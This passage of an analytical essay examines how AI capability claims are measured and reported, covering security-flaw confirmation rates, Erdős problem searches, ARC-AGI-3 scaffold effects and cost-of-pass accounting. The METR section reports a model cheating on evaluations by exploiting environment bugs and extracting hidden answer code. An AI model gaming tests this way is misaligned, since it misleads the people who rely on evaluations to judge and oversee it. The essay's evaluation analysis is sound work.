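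If the 89% agreement had held for these reports, reviewers would have confirmed at least 89% of them as high or critical, because a report keeps its rating when reviewers agree with it exactly. They confirmed 62.4% of all the reports, or 69% of those that described real flaws. That drop is too large to be chance. The April sample may have contained unusually clear cases, or some low-rated reports on which agreement was easier, and the firms may have applied different standards. The published figures are not enough to tell which of these explains the drop.

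The claim that there were thousands of serious flaws is better supported than the agreement rate. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 open-source finds that the model had rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed at that severity. This again assumes that the reviewed finds are typical. But even if reviewers confirmed the 4,450 unreviewed finds at half that rate, the total would be about 2,480.

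In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) complained that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic does publish a ledger of flaws it has reported or is preparing to report, which allows a partial check. About five months into Project Glasswing, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know better than a model whether an attacker could reach a piece of code, though some may play down flaws in their own work.

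Garrity, who works for the security-data company VulnCheck, also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of assessed finds are real, because the ledger lists 245 withdrawn finds and only 202 fixed ones. This comparison is weaker because a withdrawal can happen quickly while a fix takes time, and 2,096 finds were still waiting for one. The 245 withdrawals are 9% of the 2,736 entries, which is about what a 91.4% rate would produce if all the other entries are sound, though more withdrawals could still lower that rate. The ledger also covers only 10.5% of the 26,153 finds that Anthropic claims, so it is a poor basis for judging the rest.

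### Erdős problems and unreported failures

In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid, so false finds are less of a problem than in security. The missing information is usually how many problems the AI system failed to solve. Many recent claims concern questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a public website. The questions range from famous conjectures to problems that hardly anyone has studied.

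The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that someone who tries an AI tool on an open problem and gets nowhere has little reason to report it. If they do, the report is less likely to spread than news of a solution. In April 2026, he described the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. A database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, tries to record the failures as well. It showed success rates of 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

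Two large searches also state how many problems they covered. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used a Google model to work through 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. DAIR.AI's summary of the paper reports that the system produced 212 candidate solutions. After human experts checked these, the team counted 13 problems as addressed. That is 1.9% of the 700, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this isn't a success rate for proofs, because in eight of the 13 cases the system had found an existing solution in the literature. The other five, or 0.7% of the 700, seemed to be new. Nobody had separately checked that each of the 700 conjectures was unsolved.

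The other search, by Tsoukalas and colleagues, covered all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had by then translated into a formal language for proof checking, and resolved nine (2.5%). Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the search unambiguously resolved four of them. For the other three, it settled some parts of the problem, a variant of it or one reading of an unclear question. An announcement could therefore truthfully report nine, seven or four successes. Dividing any of these numbers by 353 would not give the share of Erdős problems solved, because the 353 statements also include variants and separate parts of the same problem.

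The choice of problems affects these rates as much as the system's ability does. The Decoder reports Tao's warning that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it, so its age is weak evidence of its difficulty. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" list, mostly by finding forgotten solutions. A system that works through the whole list will tend to collect such cases. For their fixed-budget trial, Adamczewski and Bloom instead picked 68 open problems for their difficulty and interest, and four of the five models they tested solved none.

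Successes can be important even when the success rate is low. Bloom has criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, but he and Adamczewski call the AI solutions of three well-known Erdős problems a watershed. One of these was the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Settings can change a score by more than most new models do. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games whose rules the player has to work out. It scores models on how many actions they need compared with people, so a model can finish a game and still lose points for wasted moves.

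ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same private set of games. The scores differ mainly because of the scaffold. The Standard scaffold is the same for every developer's models, and it carries forward only the visible notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long.

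ARC Prize tested both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each headline score is the best in its column, so the two come from different effort levels. This makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, where the average is 98.3%. With the Standard scaffold, a reader who saw only the best score would not know that the same model got 17.5% at low effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a larger budget does not explain the gap between the scaffolds.

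OpenAI had argued for such memory features before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% with the two features turned on. The official scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its products use. The company benefits from the higher scores, but its explanation is plausible and Astra's results fit it.

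The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other developers' models under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

A comparison is misleading when its scores come from different scaffolds. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%, and many reports compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard scaffold, and says The Next Web's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On that scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, so the mistake exaggerated a real improvement. The nearest figure for Sol with OpenAI's memory features is 38.3%, but it comes from the public games and isn't directly comparable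 with Astra's 99.9%.

### Three ways to score a cheating model

A scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours from the same runs, depending on how it treated cheating.

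METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

Suppose a model makes ten runs at one task. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats its way to a pass in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the four runs. METR made this choice across its whole set of tasks, with these results:

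| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard rule measures how often the model completes tasks in the intended way when it is free to cheat. It may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task the intended way. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. That may help in studying how models defeat controls, but it greatly overstates how much useful work the model can do.

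Discarding the runs in which a model cheated changes which tasks count toward the estimate. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. If a model cheats mainly when it cannot find an honest solution, discarding those runs also removes many of its likely failures.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It says the rate of cheating can depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a different set-up might have produced different figures. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. The standard estimate of 11.3 hours is compatible with that judgment, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts it roughly level with Claude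 Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview.

METR already had a standard rule and published the alternatives beside it, so there is little reason to suspect that it chose the rule to suit a conclusion. A developer could have used the same data and published only "over 270 hours". OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

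### A search for strategic reporting

These cases show that selection can change a result a great deal, but they don't show that developers habitually use it to make their models look better. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for strategic reporting by developers and found no statistically significant sign of it.

Their method places models and benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

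score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and α determines how quickly the score changes as the gap between capability and difficulty grows. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The difference between a model's actual and predicted scores shows where it does unexpectedly well or badly. If developers published mainly their flattering results, their published scores should tend to be higher than predicted.

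A company's published scores can be higher than expected without any intent to mislead. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming. A company that specialises in programming would also have good reason to publish its programming scores.

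Selective reporting can also go undetected by such a method because it raises the capability estimate itself. Suppose a model's scores typically fall 5 points above or below its predicted level, depending on the benchmark, and its developer publishes only the best four of ten. Those four will be about 4.5 points too high on average. If nobody else publishes the other six, the method will assign the model a higher capability, and the four scores will look normal. The 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so many results could have gone unpublished. Part of the data comes from Epoch AI's own tests, which reduces this problem because developers did not choose which of those results to publish.

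Failing to find statistically significant inflation is also weak evidence against small distortions. Suppose developers inflate their scores by 2 points, and the differences between actual and predicted scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. A comparison of 100 developer-reported scores with 100 independent ones would detect the inflation only about 29% of the time, yet 2 points would be enough to reorder closely matched models.

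Differences between scaffolds are also hard to detect this way, because the scores Epoch AI collected from outside sources were generally not produced with the same scaffold for every model. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of the five researchers, which gives it an interest in the result, although the code is public, so others can repeat the analysis. The result is a reason to doubt that large, systematic cherry-picking distorted the benchmark record up to late 2025. It doesn't show that any particular claim was free of cherry-picking, and it predates the disputes over GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

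## The cost of the successful run and the cost of the search

A developer who presents one success as an example often quotes the cost of that run. This is the hindsight cost, because nobody can tell which run will succeed until it has. The campaign cost is the total for every run in the search, and the cost per success is the campaign cost divided by the number of successes. In the invented search with a 2% success rate and two successes, the hindsight cost is $50, the campaign cost is $5,000 and the cost per success is $2,500.

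### From success rate to expected cost

Suppose someone keeps running a system until it succeeds. Each run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier runs. Let E be the expected number of runs. The searcher always pays for the first run. With probability 1 − p it fails, which puts the searcher back at the start with another E runs to expect. So

E = 1 + (1 − p)E

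and therefore E = 1/p. Multiplying by the cost of a run gives

expected cost of a success = c / p

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) named this quantity in *Cost-of-Pass* and used it to compare language models. If a model never succeeds, p is zero and its cost-of-pass is infinite.

The c in the formula is the average cost of all runs, including failures. Failures can cost more than successes, because an agent that finds a flaw can stop, while one that finds nothing may run to its limit. Suppose successful runs cost $20 and failed runs cost $50. At a success rate of 2%, there are on average 49 failures for each success, so the expected cost of a success is $20 + 49 × $50 = $2,470, more than 100 times the hindsight cost of $20.

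When all runs cost the same, the cost-of-pass is the hindsight cost divided by the success rate. It is 11% higher than the hindsight cost for a system that succeeds in 90% of runs, twice as high at 50% and 50 times as high at 2%. The price of one successful run is therefore close to the cost-of-pass on a routine task, but it can be orders of magnitude too low on a task at the edge of a system's ability.

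The cost of a search also varies widely around the average. With a 2% success rate and $50 runs, about half of searchers succeed within 35 runs, for $1,750 or less, and about one in ten succeeds within five runs, for $250 or less. But 36% need more than 50 runs. A 95% chance of success requires 149 runs, which cost $7,450, and a 99% chance requires 228, which cost $11,400.

The formula assumes that the searcher recognises a success immediately and for free, so it leaves out the cost of checking reports and repairing flaws.

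### Cost-of-pass on six sets of questions

Erol and colleagues tested ten models released between May 2024 and early 2025, with eight runs per question. For each question they took the lower of the model's cost-of-pass and the price of a human expert. They put the expert's price at $20 for a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and $58 for a question from the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond.

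The cheapest model per run was not always the cheapest per correct answer. On two-digit addition, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got about one sum in ten wrong, but a correct sum from it still cost roughly 400 times less than one from OpenAI's o1. On AIME, a run of Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.0002 and a run of OpenAI's o3-mini about $0.02. But Llama solved so few of the problems that the average cost of a solution, with experts solving the ones it missed, was $15.33, compared with $2.03 when o3-mini was used the same way.

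Almost all of that $2.03 pays for experts. Runs of o3-mini cost about two cents each and 77% succeeded, so dividing the average cost by the success rate would give less than three cents per solution. The rest is what one would expect if the model had failed all eight runs on three of the 30 problems and an expert had then solved those for $20 each. An average success rate can therefore make a set of tasks look far cheaper than it is, because it treats the successes as if they were spread across all the problems, including those the model cannot solve.

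The method can also overstate costs. A model with a 5% success rate on a problem will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time. Erol and colleagues would then count the problem as costing $20, even though the model could solve it for an expected 40 cents if someone could recognise the right answer. Eight runs are enough to estimate the cost of easy problems but not of hard ones, which dominate the average.

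As new models came out, the lowest available cost fell toward a floor estimated from the same data. The part of the cost above that floor halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and about every 7.1 months on AIME. The data cover about nine months, so the AIME figure is based on little more than one halving. Models trained to reason at length accounted for most of the progress on AIME. Without them, the lowest cost at the end of the period would have been about five times as high.

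Majority voting with three or four votes did not reduce the cost-of-pass on any of the six sets. Apart from sampling noise, it cannot do so. If one run costs c and is right with probability p, three votes cost 3c. The vote can be right only if at least one of the three answers is right, which has a probability of at most 3p. The cost per correct answer is therefore at least 3c/(3p), or c/p, the same as for single runs. Voting is useful to people who cannot check answers, but the cost-of-pass assumes that they can, so this result is not evidence against voting for them.

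### The OpenBSD campaign

Carlini and colleagues reported that their search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total, or at most about $20 per run, and that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. They immediately added that the under-$50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". That flaw was the most critical one they found, and the search also produced several dozen other findings.

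The price of a success therefore depends on what one counts as a success.

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| The successful run alone | Under $50 |
| The most critical flaw, if it has to pay for the whole campaign | Just under $20,000 |
| Each finding, if there were 40 of equal worth | About $500 |

The figure of 40 findings is an assumption, since "several dozen" could mean 24 at about $830 each or 60 at about $330. Charging the whole campaign to one flaw treats the other findings as worthless, while dividing the money equally values a flaw that lets a stranger crash OpenBSD machines over a network the same as a minor bug. Carlini and colleagues don't list the OpenBSD findings by severity, so readers can't divide the total by the number that matter to them.

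They also picked out the most critical flaw after the search. Any campaign with findings has a most critical one, so the label gives the flaw's rank within the campaign, not its severity. The most critical finding from another thousand runs on a different program might be one that few people would pay $20,000 to know about.

### What one success implies for the next search

One success in 1,000 runs is weak evidence that a company searching its own operating system should expect to spend $20,000 to find a flaw this serious. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. At $20 a run, that is a cost per success of about $3,600 to $790,000. Across that interval, a second campaign of the same size could have anywhere from a 2.5% chance of success to near certainty.

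The cost of an ordinary finding is much less uncertain because there were more such findings. If no run produced more than one, forty findings in 1,000 runs would give an interval of about 2.9% to 5.4%, or roughly $370 to $700 per finding. A developer can therefore use a single campaign to estimate the cost of finding common bugs fairly well, but not the cost of finding the rare serious flaws that make the news.

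These intervals assume that the runs were interchangeable, but each run focused on its own file, and the most promising files went first. Another thousand runs on OpenBSD would have to go to less promising files or return to files where the model had already found the easier flaws. Further flaws would therefore probably cost more to find, and the intervals don't allow for this.

A simple model of the search shows how much the choice of file affects the cost. Suppose a program has M files, only one of them contains a serious flaw, and a run on that file finds the flaw with probability q. Someone who doesn't know the right file and makes one run on every file, repeating the whole pass until a run succeeds, can expect to pay

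M × c / q

Someone who already knows which file contains the flaw can expect to pay only c/q, the cost of a run divided by its chance of finding the flaw. If there are 1,000 files, each run costs $20, and a run on the right file has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, the full search costs $40,000 on average, compared with $40 for someone who knows the right file. Outside tests that gave small models the flawed file or function are closer to the $40 case, which is one reason they cost so little.

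A good ranking of the files can legitimately close part of the gap between the two costs, because the searcher can make it before knowing where the flaw is. If the flawed file is among the top 100 and the searcher tries only those, the expected cost falls from $40,000 to $4,000. But the searcher cannot know beforehand that the file is among the top 100, and if it isn't, repeating the narrower search will never find the flaw.

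### FFmpeg, Linux and the price of an exploit

Carlini and colleagues report only the total cost of the FFmpeg search, roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs. The search found the 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones. Three of the flaws had fixes in FFmpeg 8.1 when the post appeared, and many more were going through disclosure. Dividing the total cost by those three flaws gives about $3,300 each. The true average must be lower, but readers can't calculate it because Carlini and colleagues don't report how many flaws the search found in total.

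They do not give a price for the several thousand scans of Linux that led to no working remote exploit. At $20 per scan, as on OpenBSD, 3,000 scans would have cost $60,000. The scans may still have been worth the money, since Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that it could exploit from an ordinary user's account.

Zero successes in 3,000 runs are consistent with a true success rate as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, so the cost-of-pass need not be infinite. A remote exploit could cost as little as $20,000 on average, or any larger amount. This calculation again treats the scans as interchangeable.

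Carlini and colleagues also reported the cost of their two showcase exploits for known Linux flaws. The first cost under $1,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers and took half a day. The second cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Other people's automated tests had already found both flaws, so these figures do not include the cost of finding them.

The researchers give a price for each exploit but do not mention what the failures among their 40 attempts cost, so the figures probably cover only the successful runs.

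Even so, the correction is likely to be far smaller than for OpenBSD. If each of the 40 attempts had cost $1,000 and 21 had succeeded, the cost per success would have been about $1,900. If each failure had instead cost $3,000 because the model kept trying longer, the cost per success would have been about $3,700. The two exploits may also have cost more than most of the others, because the researchers picked them to show the model's most impressive work. A typical success could therefore have cost less than the published prices, even after including its share of the failures.

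### The $50 figure without the search

Writers who cited the $50 figure did not always include the caveat about hindsight. *Claude Mythos*, an article on a small commentary site, has the subtitle "The $50 Discovery That Changed Cybersecurity Economics". It argues that expert labour used to make attacks too expensive for most criminals and that Mythos Preview has removed this barrier. The passage that draws this conclusion describes the discovery as "A 27-year-old flaw for fifty dollars" and does not mention the thousand runs or the $20,000.

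The next sentence puts the cost of "a full exploit chain" at under $1,000. The only exploit that Carlini and colleagues priced that low was for a known Linux flaw, not for the one in OpenBSD, so a reader who adds the two figures would be wrong to conclude that about $1,050 buys both a new flaw and a working attack on it.

The article's broader argument may still hold after the correction, because a well-funded criminal group could afford $20,000, and that sum could buy dozens of findings. The argument is much weaker for someone with $50, who could afford two runs at the campaign's average price. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw as serious as the OpenBSD one, two runs would have a 0.2% chance of finding such a flaw.

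### A comparison that counts failures

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) compares the costs of several scaffolds, including failed runs, on tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source software. The agent receives a vulnerable program and an entry point, but no description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the program. Each run was limited to two hours.

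Three of the scaffolds used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same ten tasks. One was the scaffold that came with the Cybench hacking exercises. In the table, any crash counts as a success. The stricter test also requires that the repaired program run normally on the same input, which is evidence that the input triggered the known flaw and not some other bug.

| Scaffold | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Successes on the stricter test | Cost per stricter success |
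|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 | 8 of 10 | $1.07 |
| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 | 5 of 10 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 | 3 of 10 | $16.45 |

A success with Cybench cost more than 11 times as much as one with OpenCode running the same model. Lu and Chen suggest this may be partly because Cybench and EnIGMA cut off older parts of the record when it grows too long, so the model may have to read and analyse the same code again. They did not test this explanation separately.

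Each scaffold had only one run per task, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary if the runs were repeated. OpenCode and Cybench had different outcomes on five tasks, and OpenCode succeeded on all five. If the two were equally good, five such differences would all favour the same scaffold about 6% of the time. Four further tests, in which Lu and Chen added cost-saving methods to each scaffold, provide better evidence. Over all five set-ups, OpenCode succeeded in 50 of 50 runs, Cybench in 21 and EnIGMA in 19, so luck is unlikely to explain OpenCode's higher success rate on these ten tasks. The exact costs are less certain, because one or two very long runs can account for much of the total cost of ten.

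Counting only successes can also reverse the conclusion about whether a cost-saving method saves money. AgentDiet uses a second model to shorten the record of what an agent has done. With the agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, it cut the total bill for the ten tasks by 26%, from $21.43 to $15.94, and the number of tasks solved stayed at eight. But on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without AgentDiet, the method raised the cost by 10%.

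A lower total cost can also mislead. Revelio, which gives the agent a ranked list of suspected flaws, reduced Cybench's total cost from $49.34 to $26.06, but it also reduced the successes from five to two, so the cost per success rose from $9.87 to $13.03. Another method, PAgent, tells the agent which parts of the program its test inputs reached. With it, Cybench solved six tasks for $15.25, or $2.54 each. Each comparison again rests on one run per task, so these figures are useful for illustrating the accounting but are weaker evidence of which method is better.

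Lu and Chen then built AVRI, a tool that helps an agent track how a program's input reaches risky code. On 20 other tasks, it lowered Codex's total cost from $132.65 to $108.75, and Codex had 17 successes with or without it. They say that the results come from one "selected" run per task and that the totals exclude development costs. A customer who uses the finished tool need not count its development as a search cost. But if Lu and Chen discarded other runs of the finished tool when selecting these, the cost of those runs should be included in its cost per success.

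The cost per success can also vary substantially when only the tasks change. Without any cost-saving method, Codex cost $2.68 per success on the first ten tasks and $7.80 on the 20 tasks in the second set, with the same model and time limit.

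## Costs outside the model runs

Even a total that includes every failed run, like the one for the OpenBSD campaign, covers only the search. Someone also has to check which reports are true, judge how serious they are and repair the software. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) splits the whole job into five stages.

| Stage | What it includes | What its cost grows with |
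|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates (G) | Model charges, test machines, storage | Number of runs |
| Validating them (V) | Reproducing each report, removing duplicates | Number of reports, true or false |
| Establishing impact (I) | Showing what an attacker could do with the flaw | Number of real flaws |
| Preparing a repair (R) | Writing the fix, the tests and an explanation | Number of real flaws |
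| Review by the maintainer (T) | Setting priorities, reviewing and releasing the fix | Number of real flaws |

If a campaign produces N candidate reports and a share π of them describe real flaws, then

cost per validated finding = (G + V) / (N × π)

For the cost of an accepted repair, R and T also go into the top of the fraction.

The denominator is the number of real flaws. Dividing by N, the number of reported flaws, would reward a system for reporting more false ones. Suppose two systems each spend $5,000 on 100 runs and each find two real flaws, but the first reports seven flaws in total and the second reports one after every run. The first costs $714 per reported flaw and the second only $50, but the second system's owner has 100 reports to check.

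### What checking adds to the 2% example

The first of those systems is the one from the invented search. If an expert needs three hours to check each report and costs $100 an hour, checking seven reports adds $2,100. The total rises from $5,000 to $7,100, and the cost per find from $2,500 to $3,550.

The same sum works for any search in which each check costs about the same:

cost per validated finding = cost per success + (cost of one check / precision)

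Here each check costs $300 and two in seven reported finds are real, so checking adds $1,050 to the cost of each real find. The table shows how this added cost changes with the share of failed runs that end in a false report.

| Failed runs that end in a false report | Reports to check | Cost of checking | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $600 | $2,800 |
| 5% | 7 | $2,100 | $3,550 |
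| 20% | 22 | $6,600 | $5,800 |
| 50% | 51 | $15,300 | $10,150 |
| All | 100 | $30,000 | $17,500 |

Once the rate of false alarms in failed runs passes about 15%, checking costs more than the runs. Pesoli and colleagues warn that a model that is cheaper to run can then cost more overall. A model that cost $5 per run but raised a false alarm in half of its failed runs would cost $7,900 per real flaw, compared with $3,550 for the model that costs $50 per run and finds the same number of flaws.

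Only real flaws reach the later stages, so the cost of those stages per real flaw doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate, but it can still be high. If each real flaw took another 20 hours to assess, repair and review, the cost per flaw in the original example would rise by $2,000, to $5,550.

### Estimates for real searches

Published accounts rarely give the hours people spent on checking. For the 112 reports Anthropic sent to Mozilla, Pesoli and colleagues assume half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. That gives $5,600 to $56,000 in total, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 security flaws. They present this range as a test of how much checking could matter, not as a measurement. The lower end seems more plausible for the checking alone, since each report came with a test that Mozilla could run.

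There is a little more evidence on the cost of establishing impact. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on Claude Opus 4.6's attempts to exploit Firefox flaws, or about $2,000 for each of the two that worked. Exploiting the browser with all its defences in place would have cost more.

Expert labour can be necessary at this stage too. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spent two days failing to get past one obstacle in the Linux kernel, until a human expert found a way around it. The paper also reports about 200 distinct crashes in Linux, of which just over 20 had received an official vulnerability number at the time of writing. The team was still disclosing the rest, so the final share may be much higher, but at that point the price per crash would have been about a tenth of the price per numbered vulnerability.

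### The work at Mozilla

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the later stages in more detail than most accounts. Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they raised too many false alarms to use on a large scale. Its newer system writes and runs a test for each suspected bug and discards any bug it cannot reproduce.

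That made checking much cheaper, but it also turned up far more real bugs to fix. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla mentions "long days" but gives no hours or costs. If each of the 271 bugs had taken ten hours of work at $100 an hour, the labour would have cost $271,000.

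Mozilla saves money at the impact stage by generally not building exploits. It rates a bug as high severity if the bug causes certain kinds of memory error, and assumes that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. This is sensible for a maintainer who intends to fix the bug anyway, but it means that the 180 bugs rated high, out of 271, have not all been shown to be exploitable. A buyer who wanted proof of impact would have to pay for it separately.

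Mozilla's engineers also had to build the system around the model, including the parts that remove duplicates and track each bug until its fix ships. They describe this work as specific to Firefox, so another project could reuse some of the search software but would have to build much of the rest itself.

### Who pays for a false report

An outsider who searches someone else's software can save money by leaving the checks to its maintainers. Mozilla calls this an "asymmetric cost", because a model can produce a plausible report cheaply while a maintainer needs time to refute it.

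The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, struggled with low-quality submissions to their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty in January 2026. In a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he wrote that the unending submissions took "a serious mental toll to manage and sometimes also a long time to debunk", and called the time and energy "completely wasted".

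ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* reports that curl once received seven submissions within sixteen hours. At three hours each, checking them would have taken one person 21 hours. According to LWN, Stenberg had already tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts.

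AI also helped curl. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted bug reports that had led to corrections. Refusing all AI-assisted reports would therefore have left real bugs in the program. Pesoli and colleagues suggest instead that whoever runs the search should pay for validation and a proposed fix before contacting the maintainer. The searcher's accounts would then include costs that otherwise fall on volunteers and go unrecorded.

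### The $152 task

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has published a much-quoted price for automated security work. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They searched open-source programs, most of which contained planted flaws, and tried to repair what they found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task and compares this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

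Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gives $152 as the cost per "task success". A success could be an input that proved a flaw, a repair, a verdict on a supplied bug report, or a bundle linking several of these. One flaw could therefore produce several successes, whereas a bounty normally pays per distinct flaw.

Counting duplicates probably lowered the price of $152 per success further. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so that price implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's records in *SoK*, and their counts add up to only 590 submissions without duplicates, even including incorrect ones. One team's system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed. DARPA does not explain its count, but 2,360 is hard to reach without including such repeats.

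The same records give a rough price per distinct flaw. Team Atlanta, which won, spent about $103,000 and proved 43 flaws, or $2,400 each. Theori, which came third, spent about $32,000 and proved 34, or roughly $940 each. This spending also covered repairs and failed searches. Both prices per flaw are still lower than many bounties, so DARPA may well be right that the systems are cheap to run, but they are about 6 to 16 times the advertised $152.

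Only $82,000 of the $359,000 went on models. Most of the rest paid for rented computers, which the systems used for tasks such as running the programs on millions of test inputs. Counting only model charges would have missed more than three quarters of the running costs.

The $359,000 excludes the cost of developing the systems over the two-year competition. It also excludes the organisers' work, which included supplying each program with entry points for testing. The top three prizes alone came to $8.5 million, far more than the bill for the final, though prizes don't measure development costs.

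Zhang and colleagues also measured some of the human labour in a side experiment. They gave two AI agents the competition's 63 planted flaws, with an input that triggered each one, and asked for repairs. The model charges were $341. One agent's repairs passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected them for 20 of those. The other agent's repairs passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected them for 26. Some repairs stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

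The review took two person-weeks. At 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, that is $8,000, or more than 23 times the $341 in model charges. The model charges come to about $5 for each of the 64 cases with a correct repair, and adding the review raises that to about $130. Without the review, the researchers would have counted 110 successes, 46 of them wrongly.

### DeepSeek's training runs

Developers leave out similar costs when they quote the price of training a model. In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in the report that this figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data.

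Those experiments are much like the failed runs of a search. A developer tries many designs on a smaller scale, drops most of them and uses the best in the final run. The $5.6 million covers only that last step, so anyone who quotes it as the cost of developing V3 leaves out the cost of the search. DeepSeek stated the qualification clearly, so the fault lies with those who repeated the number without it.

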